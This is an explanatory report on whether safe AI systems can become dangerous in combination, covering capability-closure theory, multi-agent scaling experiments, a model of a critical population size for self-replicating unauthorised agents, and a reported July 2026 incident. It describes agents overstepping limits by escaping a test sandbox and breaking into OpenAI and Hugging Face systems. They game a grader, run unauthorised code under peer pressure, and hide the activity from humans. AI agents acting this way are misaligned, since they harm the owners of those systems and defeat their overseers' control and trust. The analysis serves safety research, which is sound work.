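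Checking takes far less computation for someone who knows the rules. Adding abilities never shrinks a closure, so if all ten systems are safe together, every smaller group is safe too, and one calculation covers all 1,023 groups. With $n$ abilities and $m$ rules that have at most $k$ conditions each, the calculation takes roughly $n+mk$ steps. For 1,000 abilities and 5,000 rules with up to four conditions each, that is about 21,000 steps, which a computer can do almost instantly.

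If the ten systems are unsafe together, their owner will want to know which smaller groups are still safe to use. The owner could check any group against a list of all the minimal unsafe sets, but that list can be very long. Suppose a forbidden result requires ten conditions, and each condition has its own two abilities, either of which can meet it. These twenty abilities then form at least $2^{10}=1{,}024$ minimal unsafe sets.

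A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), makes the stronger claim that deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that probably no method is fast in every case. This looks like a mistake. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is hard, but the definition provides a fast way to check a single set. The check computes the closure of the set to confirm that it is unsafe, then removes each ability in turn and confirms that the rest is safe. For a set of ten abilities, this takes eleven quick calculations.

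The follow-up also proves that the framework is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a rule language that database researchers have studied for decades. Engineers can therefore use existing Datalog methods, including ways to update a closure without recalculating it all when someone adds or removes a rule.

### How common the dangerous combinations are

The theorem shows that safe systems can form an unsafe group, but not how often they do. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, all involving AI agents that used multiple tools, and looked for joint dependencies, which are steps that need several abilities at once. They appeared in 42.6% of the tasks, with 47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more collections that include independent information about which steps depend on which.

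The 42.6% figure shows that rules with several conditions are common in ordinary work, so the theorem isn't about a rare special case. The figure doesn't measure danger, since a task with a joint dependency may be as harmless as booking a trip. Spera did not find that any of the recorded tasks had caused a safety incident. A rule with several conditions can make a group dangerous only if its result is harmful and its conditions are spread over systems that can work together.

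Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for harmful combinations among 1,520 add-ons from a public registry that give AI agents new abilities, such as reading files or sending data over the internet. A program checked each add-on for ten forbidden combinations of abilities and found none in 651 of them. It flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 add-ons because the two together had a forbidden combination. A typical flagged pair was a spending tracker that reads files and a productivity tool that connects to the internet.

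Most of these warnings were false alarms. The program searched for telltale words and code, so it sometimes flagged abilities that the add-ons didn't have. Two AI models and a human reviewer examined 200 of the matches, and the human made the final decision. Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 18% of all the matches were real risks. If the same share of flagged pairs were real risks, about 4% of all the pairs, or some 8,600, would be risky even though each add-on had passed.

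An agent with a dangerous combination of abilities may still refuse to use it. Wang and colleagues found that whether a model complied with a harmful request depended mainly on which model it was. Installing a risky pair of add-ons did not make models more likely to comply. A closure, like a capability threshold, therefore does not show how likely a system is to use its abilities.

Separate AI models can complement one another in the same way. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people could complete some harmful tasks far more often with a combination of models than with any one of them, even when each model was safe on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly advises organisations that deploy several agents to test how they interact, even if each agent has already been judged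 safe.

### What computer security already knew

According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Daryl McCullough showed in 1987 that, under several standard definitions of security, connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. This is a problem for engineers, who would like to verify each part of a system separately because different teams usually build the parts and the finished system is too complex to analyse all at once.

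The textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* gives an example from American rules for computers that handled classified information. A computer with a certain security rating could hold information from Unclassified up to Secret, or from Confidential up to Top Secret. No computer was allowed to handle both Unclassified and Top Secret information. But connecting two approved computers, one of each kind, so that they could exchange Secret files created a network that handled everything from Unclassified to Top Secret.

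The chapter also describes a device that is provably secure until someone connects one of its outputs to one of its inputs. In simplified form, it takes two secret bits, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and scrambles them with a random bit $R$ to produce a public bit:

$$L=H_1\oplus H_2\oplus R$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means the result is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Anyone who sees $L$ without knowing $R$ learns nothing about the secrets. The device also sends $R$ out through a separate secret channel. If an engineer connects that channel to the second input, $H_2$ becomes equal to $R$. The two copies of $R$ cancel out, leaving $L=H_1$, so the device publishes the first secret.

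Feedback of this kind is a common reason why secure systems become insecure when combined. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) found that a large class of security properties generally still holds when each system passes its output to the next in a chain, but often fails when information can also flow back. Some stricter properties hold in both arrangements, so designers can sometimes avoid the problem by requiring a stricter property of each part. Avoiding it is harder with groups of AI agents, which usually send messages in both directions.

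The security literature describes another way safe systems can become unsafe together, which Spera's minimal example leaves out. In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian describe a company that buys a research organisation. Alice, a supervisor there, can read Bob's files, but Bob is not allowed to read hers. At the parent company, Diana can read the files of Charles, a vice president. After the merger, Charles gets access to Alice's files and Bob gets access to Diana's. Bob can now reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles.

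No step in this chain needs two conditions at once. Spera argues that only joint conditions cause the problem, which is true as long as combining the systems leaves the rules unchanged. But the merger added two rules, one for Charles and one for Bob. Companies also add rules whenever they give one agent access to another's files or tools, so they need to repeat the safety check each time.

Gong and Qian found that checking a proposed set of connections is quick. Choosing the largest set that keeps everything secure is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A company may therefore find it easy to confirm that its agents are connected safely but hard to find out whether it could safely connect more.

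### Limits of the framework

In Spera's framework, a system either has an ability or lacks it, but real systems often succeed only some of the time. If an agent finds a serious software flaw in one attempt out of ten, it is unclear whether its capability set should include finding flaws. Leaving the ability out hides a danger, but including it makes the agent look as dangerous as one that always succeeds. *Unsafe Only in Combination* deals with part of this problem by giving unsafe combinations different weights. Its software uses these weights to change or block an agent's risky actions with as little disruption as possible. In tests, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 27% to about 1%.

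The framework also assumes that any rule can draw on all the abilities in a group. This is a sensible worst case, but it can make a group look more dangerous than it is. For example, an agent that can read private files and an agent that can send messages cannot leak anything together if they have no way to exchange information.

The framework also cannot represent a system that makes a group safer. If a company adds an agent to watch the others and block harmful actions, the closure stays the same or grows, because the new agent can only add abilities. Drexler's critic systems would therefore never improve the result of a safety check, however well they worked.

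Minerva CQ has filed a patent related to the work, so it may have a commercial interest in the framework's success. This hardly affects the theorem, which anyone can check by hand in a few minutes. It is more of a concern for the 42.6% figure, because a single team produced it with its own method and nobody has yet published an independent replication.

The most serious limit is that someone must know the rules in advance. A closure includes only results that follow from the listed rules, so if nobody has realised that two abilities are dangerous together, the calculation will classify the pair as safe. Engineers can list the permissions in a payment system and work out most of what they allow. Nobody can be confident that such a list is complete for general AI models, because they can find uses for a tool that its designers never considered. Spera extracts rules from recordings of past tasks,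 but these recordings show only combinations that some agent has already used.

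## Whether cooperating agents can cross a threshold that one agent cannot

In Spera's framework, a group gains nothing from extra copies of the same system. Experiments have found that extra copies can bring anything from large gains to large losses, depending on the task.

### Teams with the same computation as one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Each team had the same total computation budget as a single agent, so it could not do better just by using more computation. In the main experiments, all members of a team ran on the same model.

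Teams did best at financial analysis. A single agent scored 34.9% on average, while a team with an orchestrator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. In a team, one agent could follow the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do these jobs in turn and examined less information.

Teams did worst at crafting objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent scored 56.8%, and the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. To build a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The team used much of its budget on messages.

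Across all six sets of tasks, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. The best predictor of a team's effect was how well a single agent did. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents rarely helped, because there was less room for improvement and the overhead of coordination was just as large.

Six sets of tasks are not much to base such a rule on. The Minecraft tasks were above the 45% line and hard to divide, so either could explain why teams failed at them. A single agent scored 34.4% on command-line tasks, which is below the line, yet teams with an orchestrator did 19% worse. Kim and colleagues call the line a "practical selection rule" and not a universal principle in the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. If the rule holds, it is not very reassuring about loss of control, because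 teams have the most room to help on tasks at which a single agent nearly always fails.

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. With one of Google's weaker models, performance peaked at seven agents. Reasoning turns grew much faster than team size, and their fitted formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit in app development, where each agent used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in groups of about eight.

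Agents can also be bad at working together. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job. Better models alone may not solve this. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models that were told to help and lost nothing by helping, and found that capability did not predict cooperation.

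### A thousand agents with a deadline

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups and gave each agent its own computation. The agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had six hours to rebuild a large program from scratch. They could run the original but could not read its code or use the internet. They worked without an orchestrator, choosing their own tasks, posting discoveries on a shared board and merging their code into a common version. Zhan and colleagues then measured how many hidden tests the new program passed.

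On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the average pass rate was 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. One of the programs, the document converter pandoc, was tested with up to 1,024 agents. Its pass rate was 33.9% with one agent, 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

These gains required much more working time. Allowing for staggered starts, the 1,024 agents had about 4,800 hours between them, or 800 times as much as the single agent. Increasing the number of agents from 128 to 1,024 provided about seven times as much working time but added only four percentage points.

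Part of the gain was speed. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while the single agent needed more than two hours to get that far. Nobody knows whether the single agent would have reached 55% if it had worked for months. If it would have, the group's only advantage was speed. But it might have got stuck, because a single agent has only one limited working memory and may keep returning to the same bad idea.

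The agents also began to specialise, although their instructions were identical except for a worker number. In the group of 128, they chose reviewers for their code according to experience. In the group of 1,024, several agents worked as integrators, merging other agents' code. The agents differed in their roles but not their abilities, since they all ran on the same model and another could take over if one failed. Zhan and colleagues did not run a version in which the agents had to stay generalists, so the experiment does not show how much the roles contributed.

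### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a much larger group of agents to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody had known whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

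According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. GPT-6 Astra then needed 17 hours to write and check a version that a computer could verify.

If those tokens all came from the 10,000 agents, each agent wrote about 13 million, or 41 per second. One agent at that speed would have taken about 100 years to write them all. The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. This fits with Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026),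 which reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

The result shows that a huge group of agents can do research at the highest level, but not that the problem needed a huge group. Nearly 100 of the agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution as a starting point. During the work, it also switched them to a better version of the model and shared the most useful ideas from each group with the others. Any of these changes might explain the success. OpenAI has not reported what 100 agents, or one agent with the same computation, would have achieved.

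### Specialisation, numbers and computation

The financial analysis experiment is the clearest evidence that organisation helps. The teams had no extra computation, so their gains came from dividing the work, but they divided it among copies of one general model. Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in a web research test. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams without an orchestrator gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. This is weak evidence about specialised systems, because the models differed mainly in strength rather than in what they were good at.

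Extra agents also help by bringing extra computation. Zhan and colleagues, like OpenAI, increased the number of agents and the computation together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. This hardly matters for many safety questions, because anyone who starts another thousand agents also supplies the computation to run them. It does matter for testing, because if one agent with enough computation could do everything a group can, a company could study the group's abilities by running one agent for longer. Anthropic's search for software flaws suggests this may be possible, since cooperating agents did about as well on the core code as agents working separately with the same computation.

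With a deadline, one agent working for a long time is no longer interchangeable with many agents working in parallel. A single agent can't do 100 years of work in four days, however much its owner is willing to pay, because each step of its reasoning has to wait for the one before. Attempts to escape human control may well have deadlines, since people will sooner or later notice and respond.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers alone

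Holden Karnofsky, who proposed building AI as a tool in 2012, argued ten years later that AI systems could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, he starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes $10^{30}$ operations and that running it takes $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computers used for training could then run the finished system for

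$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}}=10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

They could run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing for AI is growing tenfold each year. They calculate that if this growth held for ten years, developers could run ten billion AI instances for each one they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

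Karnofsky assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it, and asks only whether they would succeed. He argues that such a large population would probably find some way to protect itself if people tried to switch off the servers. He also argues that spreading AI across many companies and governments would not keep the systems in check if they sided with one another against people.

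The last 900 agents on pandoc added little, but they all worked on one program. A population of agents as large as a country's can do millions of separate jobs, so the pandoc result does not refute this argument. The assumption that the agents would cooperate is more doubtful. Copies of one model often make the same choices, which could help them act together, but in Anthropic's experiments copies with conflicting tasks fought each other.

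The argument also applies only to general systems, since three hundred million chess programs could not run an economy or an army. By this argument, a large enough number of human-level copies could have a decisive strategic advantage that none of them has alone, so the danger point is far below the individual ability that Bostrom had in mind. Karnofsky does not try to calculate the smallest number of copies needed.

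### A critical size for a population of agents

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, calculate a critical number for a narrower event, in which a population of unauthorised agents starts to grow by itself. Their idea comes from ecology. In 1932, Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. When animals depend on each other in this way, a species may have a critical population size, below which it dies out and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

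The model starts with $N$ agents that do not cooperate. In each round, every agent tries to add new members to the population and succeeds with probability $q$. A successful agent adds $\kappa$ new agents on average. In the same round, the population loses a fraction $\mu$ of its members, for example because people shut them down. If a round lasts for a time $\tau$, the population changes at the rate

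$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt}=N(\kappa q-\mu)$$

The population grows if the agents' success rate $q$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$ and shrinks if it is smaller. Suppose $\kappa=1$ and $\mu=0.2$, so the agents need a success rate above 20%, but theirs is only 10%. In an average round, ten agents then gain one member and lose two, while a thousand gain 100 and lose 200. Both populations shrink by 10%. Since population size makes no difference, the only threshold is in the individual agent's ability, and testing one agent would be enough to show whether it has been crossed.

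Now suppose the agents cooperate on one joint attempt per round, which succeeds with probability $p(N)$. If it succeeds, all of them benefit and the population gains $\kappa N$ members. The equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt}=N\left[\kappa\,p(N)-\mu\right]$$

The break-even success rate is still $p_{\text{crit}}=\mu/\kappa$. But the success rate can now rise with the number of agents, so a large population may exceed the break-even rate even if a small one does not.

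To find out how $p$ depends on $N$, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching set of possible steps, like a maze in which every path splits into $B$ new ones at each junction. The agents succeed if they search deep enough, but they don't know in advance how deep that is. The model assumes that searching a little deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. If $d$ is the depth and $\rho$ is the rate at which cases are solved, then

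$$\frac{dp}{dd}=\rho(1-p)$$

Suppose a laboratory has tested a group of $N_{\text{ref}}$ agents, which searched to depth $d_{\text{ref}}$ and succeeded with probability $p_{\text{ref}}$. Solving the equation from that starting point gives

$$1-p=(1-p_{\text{ref}})\,e^{-\rho(d-d_{\text{ref}})}$$

Each extra level of depth multiplies the number of paths by $B$, and so requires about $B$ times as much work. If twice as many agents do twice as much useful work, a group of $N$ agents can reach an extra depth of

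$$d-d_{\text{ref}}=\frac{\ln(N/N_{\text{ref}})}{\ln B}$$

Putting this into the previous equation, and writing $\beta$ for $\rho/\ln B$, gives

$$p(N)=1-(1-p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how much the agents gain by cooperating. Each time the population doubles, the probability of failure shrinks by a factor of $2^{-\beta}$. The critical population size is the value of $N$ at which $p(N)$ equals $p_{\text{crit}}$:

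$$N_{\text{crit}}=N_{\text{ref}}\times\biggl(\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{crit}}}\biggr)^{1/\beta}$$

### A worked example

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%. The break-even rate is 20% and $\beta$ is 0.035. The critical size is therefore

$$N_{\text{crit}}=16\times\left(\frac{0.90}{0.80}\right)^{1/0.035}\approx 463$$

With $\kappa=1$ and $\mu=0.2$, as before, populations of different sizes would change as follows:

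| Agents | Success rate | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

The success rate rises slowly and smoothly, with no jump at 463 agents, but above that number the population tends to grow instead of shrink. The laboratory would see its 16 agents dwindle and might conclude that the model was safe, although 1,000 copies of it would on average multiply.

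A slightly better model has a much lower critical size. If the 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time, it would be

$$16\times\left(\frac{0.85}{0.80}\right)^{1/0.035}\approx 90$$

An improvement of five percentage points thus cuts the critical size to about a fifth. The result is this sensitive because the exponent, $1/0.035$, is almost 29. The critical size is also sensitive to defences. If people shut down 25% of the agents in each round instead of 20%, it rises from 463 to about 2,900, and at 40% it is about 1.7 million. If the agents lose at least as many members in a round as a successful attempt would add, the population cannot grow, whatever its size.

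These figures are averages. At the critical size with $\kappa=1$, the joint attempt has a 20% chance of success. Success would take the population from 463 to about 833 by the end of the round, and failure would reduce it to about 370. By chance, a population below the critical size can therefore grow and one above it can die out, so a company that kept its population just below 463 would have very little protection.

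A population of agents that passes the critical size may still be under human control. If it grows by 2% in each round, it might take many rounds to become dangerous, and people who noticed the growth could shut down agents faster. They would lose control only if they noticed too late or could not shut down enough agents.

### How far the assumptions hold

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that existing populations are near a critical size. They list their assumptions so that others can test them. One is that the loss rate stays the same however many agents there are, but a large population may be easier to notice, which could raise the rate. In the example, each doubling of the population adds at most 2.2 percentage points to the success rate. If the loss rate also rose by 2.2 points with each doubling, the success rate would never catch up with it, and there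 would be no critical size.

The model also assumes unlimited resources. If computers became scarce, a successful attempt would add fewer agents, and the population's growth would slow and eventually stop. There could still be a critical size at which the population started to grow.

A less obvious assumption is that each success adds members in proportion to the group's size. This would make sense if one discovery helped every agent equally. If each success instead added a fixed number of agents, say 32, a group of 16 in the example would break even, gaining and losing 3.2 agents on average. A group of a thousand would gain about 7 and lose 200, so large populations would shrink and there would be no takeoff.

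Some tasks may require an idea or ability that no copy of the AI model has. The search formula does not account for this, so it implies that a large enough group can succeed at anything. If the missing idea or ability were essential in 85% of cases, the success rate could never exceed 15%, and no number of copies would reach the break-even rate of 20%. Adding a specialised system with the missing ability could remove this limit, but the mathematical model does not cover that change because it keeps the mix of agents fixed as their number grows. A specialist can therefore make success possible, and adding copies can then make it more likely.

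Crawley and Tanaka also examine what happens when coordination gets harder. In the basic model, twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. If doubling the number of agents increased useful work by only about 65%, the critical size would be 1,714 instead of 463. If useful work levelled off because of a bottleneck, such as an overloaded orchestrator, the critical size would be about 550 in their example, and there would be no critical size if $\beta$ were below about 0.026. If agents in very large groups got in each other's way so much that total work fell, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 would grow.

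Experiments have found different effects from adding agents to a team. In Minecraft, even a few agents got in each other's way. In the software test, more than 1,000 agents kept making progress, though with diminishing returns. Agents that get in the way can also stop working or form separate groups, and total work would then level off rather than fall.

The biggest uncertainty is $\beta$, because nobody has measured it for the task in the model. The closest evidence is OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, Crawley and Tanaka get values of $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how long the agents reason. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the critical size is about 1,800 at the lowest value and 88 at the highest. On a test of difficult web searches, $\beta$ is between 0.113 and 0.328, which would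 give critical sizes between 45 and 23. Each value of $\beta$ rests on only three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending the curves to larger groups.

The pandoc results cover a much wider range. A $\beta$ of about 0.056 fits the pass rates for 1 and 1,024 agents. With that value, the formula predicts 49.5% for 128 agents, close to the 50.9% that Zhan and colleagues measured. This suggests the shape of the curve is realistic for at least one task. But the share of tests a program passes is not the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and rebuilding a document converter is very different from adding agents to a population.

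The model's estimate of the benefit of adding agents might also be too low. If groups of 16 failed independently, the chance of two groups both failing would be $0.9^2$, or 81%, whereas the formula gives a group of 32 an 88% chance of failure. If the groups also shared their successes, the critical size would be only about 34. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their failures are probably not independent, but nobody has measured how strongly they are correlated on this task.

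### Raising the number of agents gradually

Crawley and Tanaka conclude that companies should test how abilities change with the number of agents before deploying large groups. They propose "population pacing", in which a company increases the number of agents step by step in a controlled environment. At each step, the company would measure how often the group succeeds, and estimate how many agents a success could add and how quickly people could shut agents down. It would use these figures to calculate the critical size, and keep its deployments below that size. It would repeat the process for every new model, since better models have lower critical sizes. They see this as a supplement to Amodei's proposal to pace the capabilities of the models themselves.

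OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, but it ran about 10,000 together on Navier–Stokes, more than 600 times as many. The tasks differ, but a company that can run 10,000 agents on mathematics can also run them on other problems.

Closing the gap would take many agent runs. In the example, the success rate rises from 10% with 16 agents to about 14% with 64. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a laboratory would need roughly 920 attempts with each group, or some 59,000 agent runs for the group of 64 alone. Larger groups would need more runs, and a small error in $\beta$ would still cause a large error in the estimated critical size, so a cautious company would have to keep its groups far smaller than that estimate.

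A limit on numbers also has to apply to each group of agents that can work together, which is what the model means by a population. A company could therefore run 10,000 agents in 100 groups of 100 that cannot communicate with each other, and keep each group below a critical size of 463. The company would lose the benefits of larger groups, and its limit would not cover agents from other companies that joined a group.

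The agents would also have to stay isolated. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents set up their own message board and used it to share what they had found.

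## The July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Between 8 and 19 July, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them organised themselves on a message board that nobody had authorised.

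Within days, AI executives pressed OpenAI for an explanation, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical account of the break-ins and its response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the fullest account of the group of agents the same day, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

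### How the message board began

Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw named in the task gives no access to the flag. The agents rarely gave up. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

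The agents had done something similar in May, during training. One that lacked a file left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents to upload it, and others found the note and added their own. OpenAI believes they learned this from training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. The company erased this first message board when it rebuilt the server in early July.

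On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a new request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The board gained members because OpenAI kept launching agents that found it, whereas the population in Crawley and Tanaka's model grows by itself.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to cheat this check, although OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not include it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Their mistake spread easily, perhaps because copies of one model tend to find the same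 arguments convincing.

### A coordinator and its assignments

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the second agent took over much of the organising. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," it reasoned. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with the second agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

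The coordinator was influential but did not command the whole group. While it was active, it sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. That attack began on 9 July, when the founder asked whether anyone could get into a restricted dataset there. The next day, another agent that had taken up the search found a way in and shared it with everyone.

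About 700 agents eventually took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were seeking information about the grader, while 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. If the analysis is roughly right, most of the agents did not need orders, because they were already seeking what the attack might provide.

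### Rules and restraint

The agents also developed rules for sharing work. They could use HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a plan, and each project could have an owner. Once, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate with a copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate. The rules did not always work this well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none of them replied.

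Agents began to sign important messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted in another's name. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Agents that found the board later also adopted the practice, so the group's customs could outlast the agents that introduced them.

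Agents often showed less restraint because they were part of the group. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, but one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

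Occasionally the group restrained an agent instead. An agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. A few agents refused to take part in the attack.

None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. This counts against Drexler's argument that collusion fails if a single critic reports it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of telling a human, at least one would almost certainly have done so. But nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, and Drexler recommended critics with different training. Also, nobody had asked the agents to watch each other, and some saw no way to reach a person.

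### Agents that gave up their own task

Some agents tried to help the others by volunteering for experiments that might crash their own run or make their task impossible to complete. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computing budget left and urged them to take part. One recruiter told a hesitant agent that the result would save hundreds of others. Another agent still had a very large budget when its peers asked it to finish early for an experiment. It worried about wasting the budget, but concluded that the sacrifice was rational.

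Many volunteers thought they were sacrificing little, because they had already seen the flag and believed the grader would fail them for that anyway. But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, in which an agent benefits from the work of others without contributing. The agents often mentioned helping peers or "the collective" in their reasoning.

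The group could learn from an experiment even when the agent running it stopped working. One agent announced a test that could crash it permanently and never reported back. The other agents warned that the test was probably fatal, and later told everyone not to repeat it.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. For example, the group learned part of how the real grader worked. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the answer is graded. In the group, one agent could submit an answer and arrange for the others to receive information about the grading afterwards.

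In this case, having many copies did more than speed up the work. Some tasks require experiments that may destroy the agent running them. A lone agent destroyed this way can't try again, but in a group, the remaining agents can learn from the result and continue. A group can therefore gain an ability that a single agent lacks, even when there is no deadline.

The evidence for the other milestones is weaker. Nobody has given a single agent the same total computation and compared the results. The investigators say that without further experiments it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were. They also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the group had not found a general way to deceive the grader it imagined.

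The incident shows little about specialised systems, because the agents ran on two general models. They divided up roles, such as coordinator, recruiter or researcher, much as the agents in the pandoc experiment had done. But their circumstances differed. One agent had a large budget, another was about to finish, and a third had already got into a system the others could not reach. These differences made it useful for the agents to work together, even though they had much the same skills.

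The group also shows why it matters whether a threshold applies to one agent or to many. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level by what a model can do without human help. In the attack, hundreds of agents worked together without human help, and OpenAI says that pooling their work took them well beyond what any one of them might have achieved. Testing one agent alone could have put the same model below the Critical level.

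### An investigation that relied on AI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. This was too much to read in the time they had, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis and checked samples by hand.

The agents used to study the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in it. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and they often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators warn that this may have made the group seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was. They noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but could not rule it out. The basic counts are easier to trust than the explanations of the agents' behaviour,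 because a simple text search can find an agent's messages, but its motives have to be inferred.

The investigators' picture of the incident changed considerably as they got more data. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. The final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board, but included almost nothing from before 7 July or after 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the later break-in at the company.

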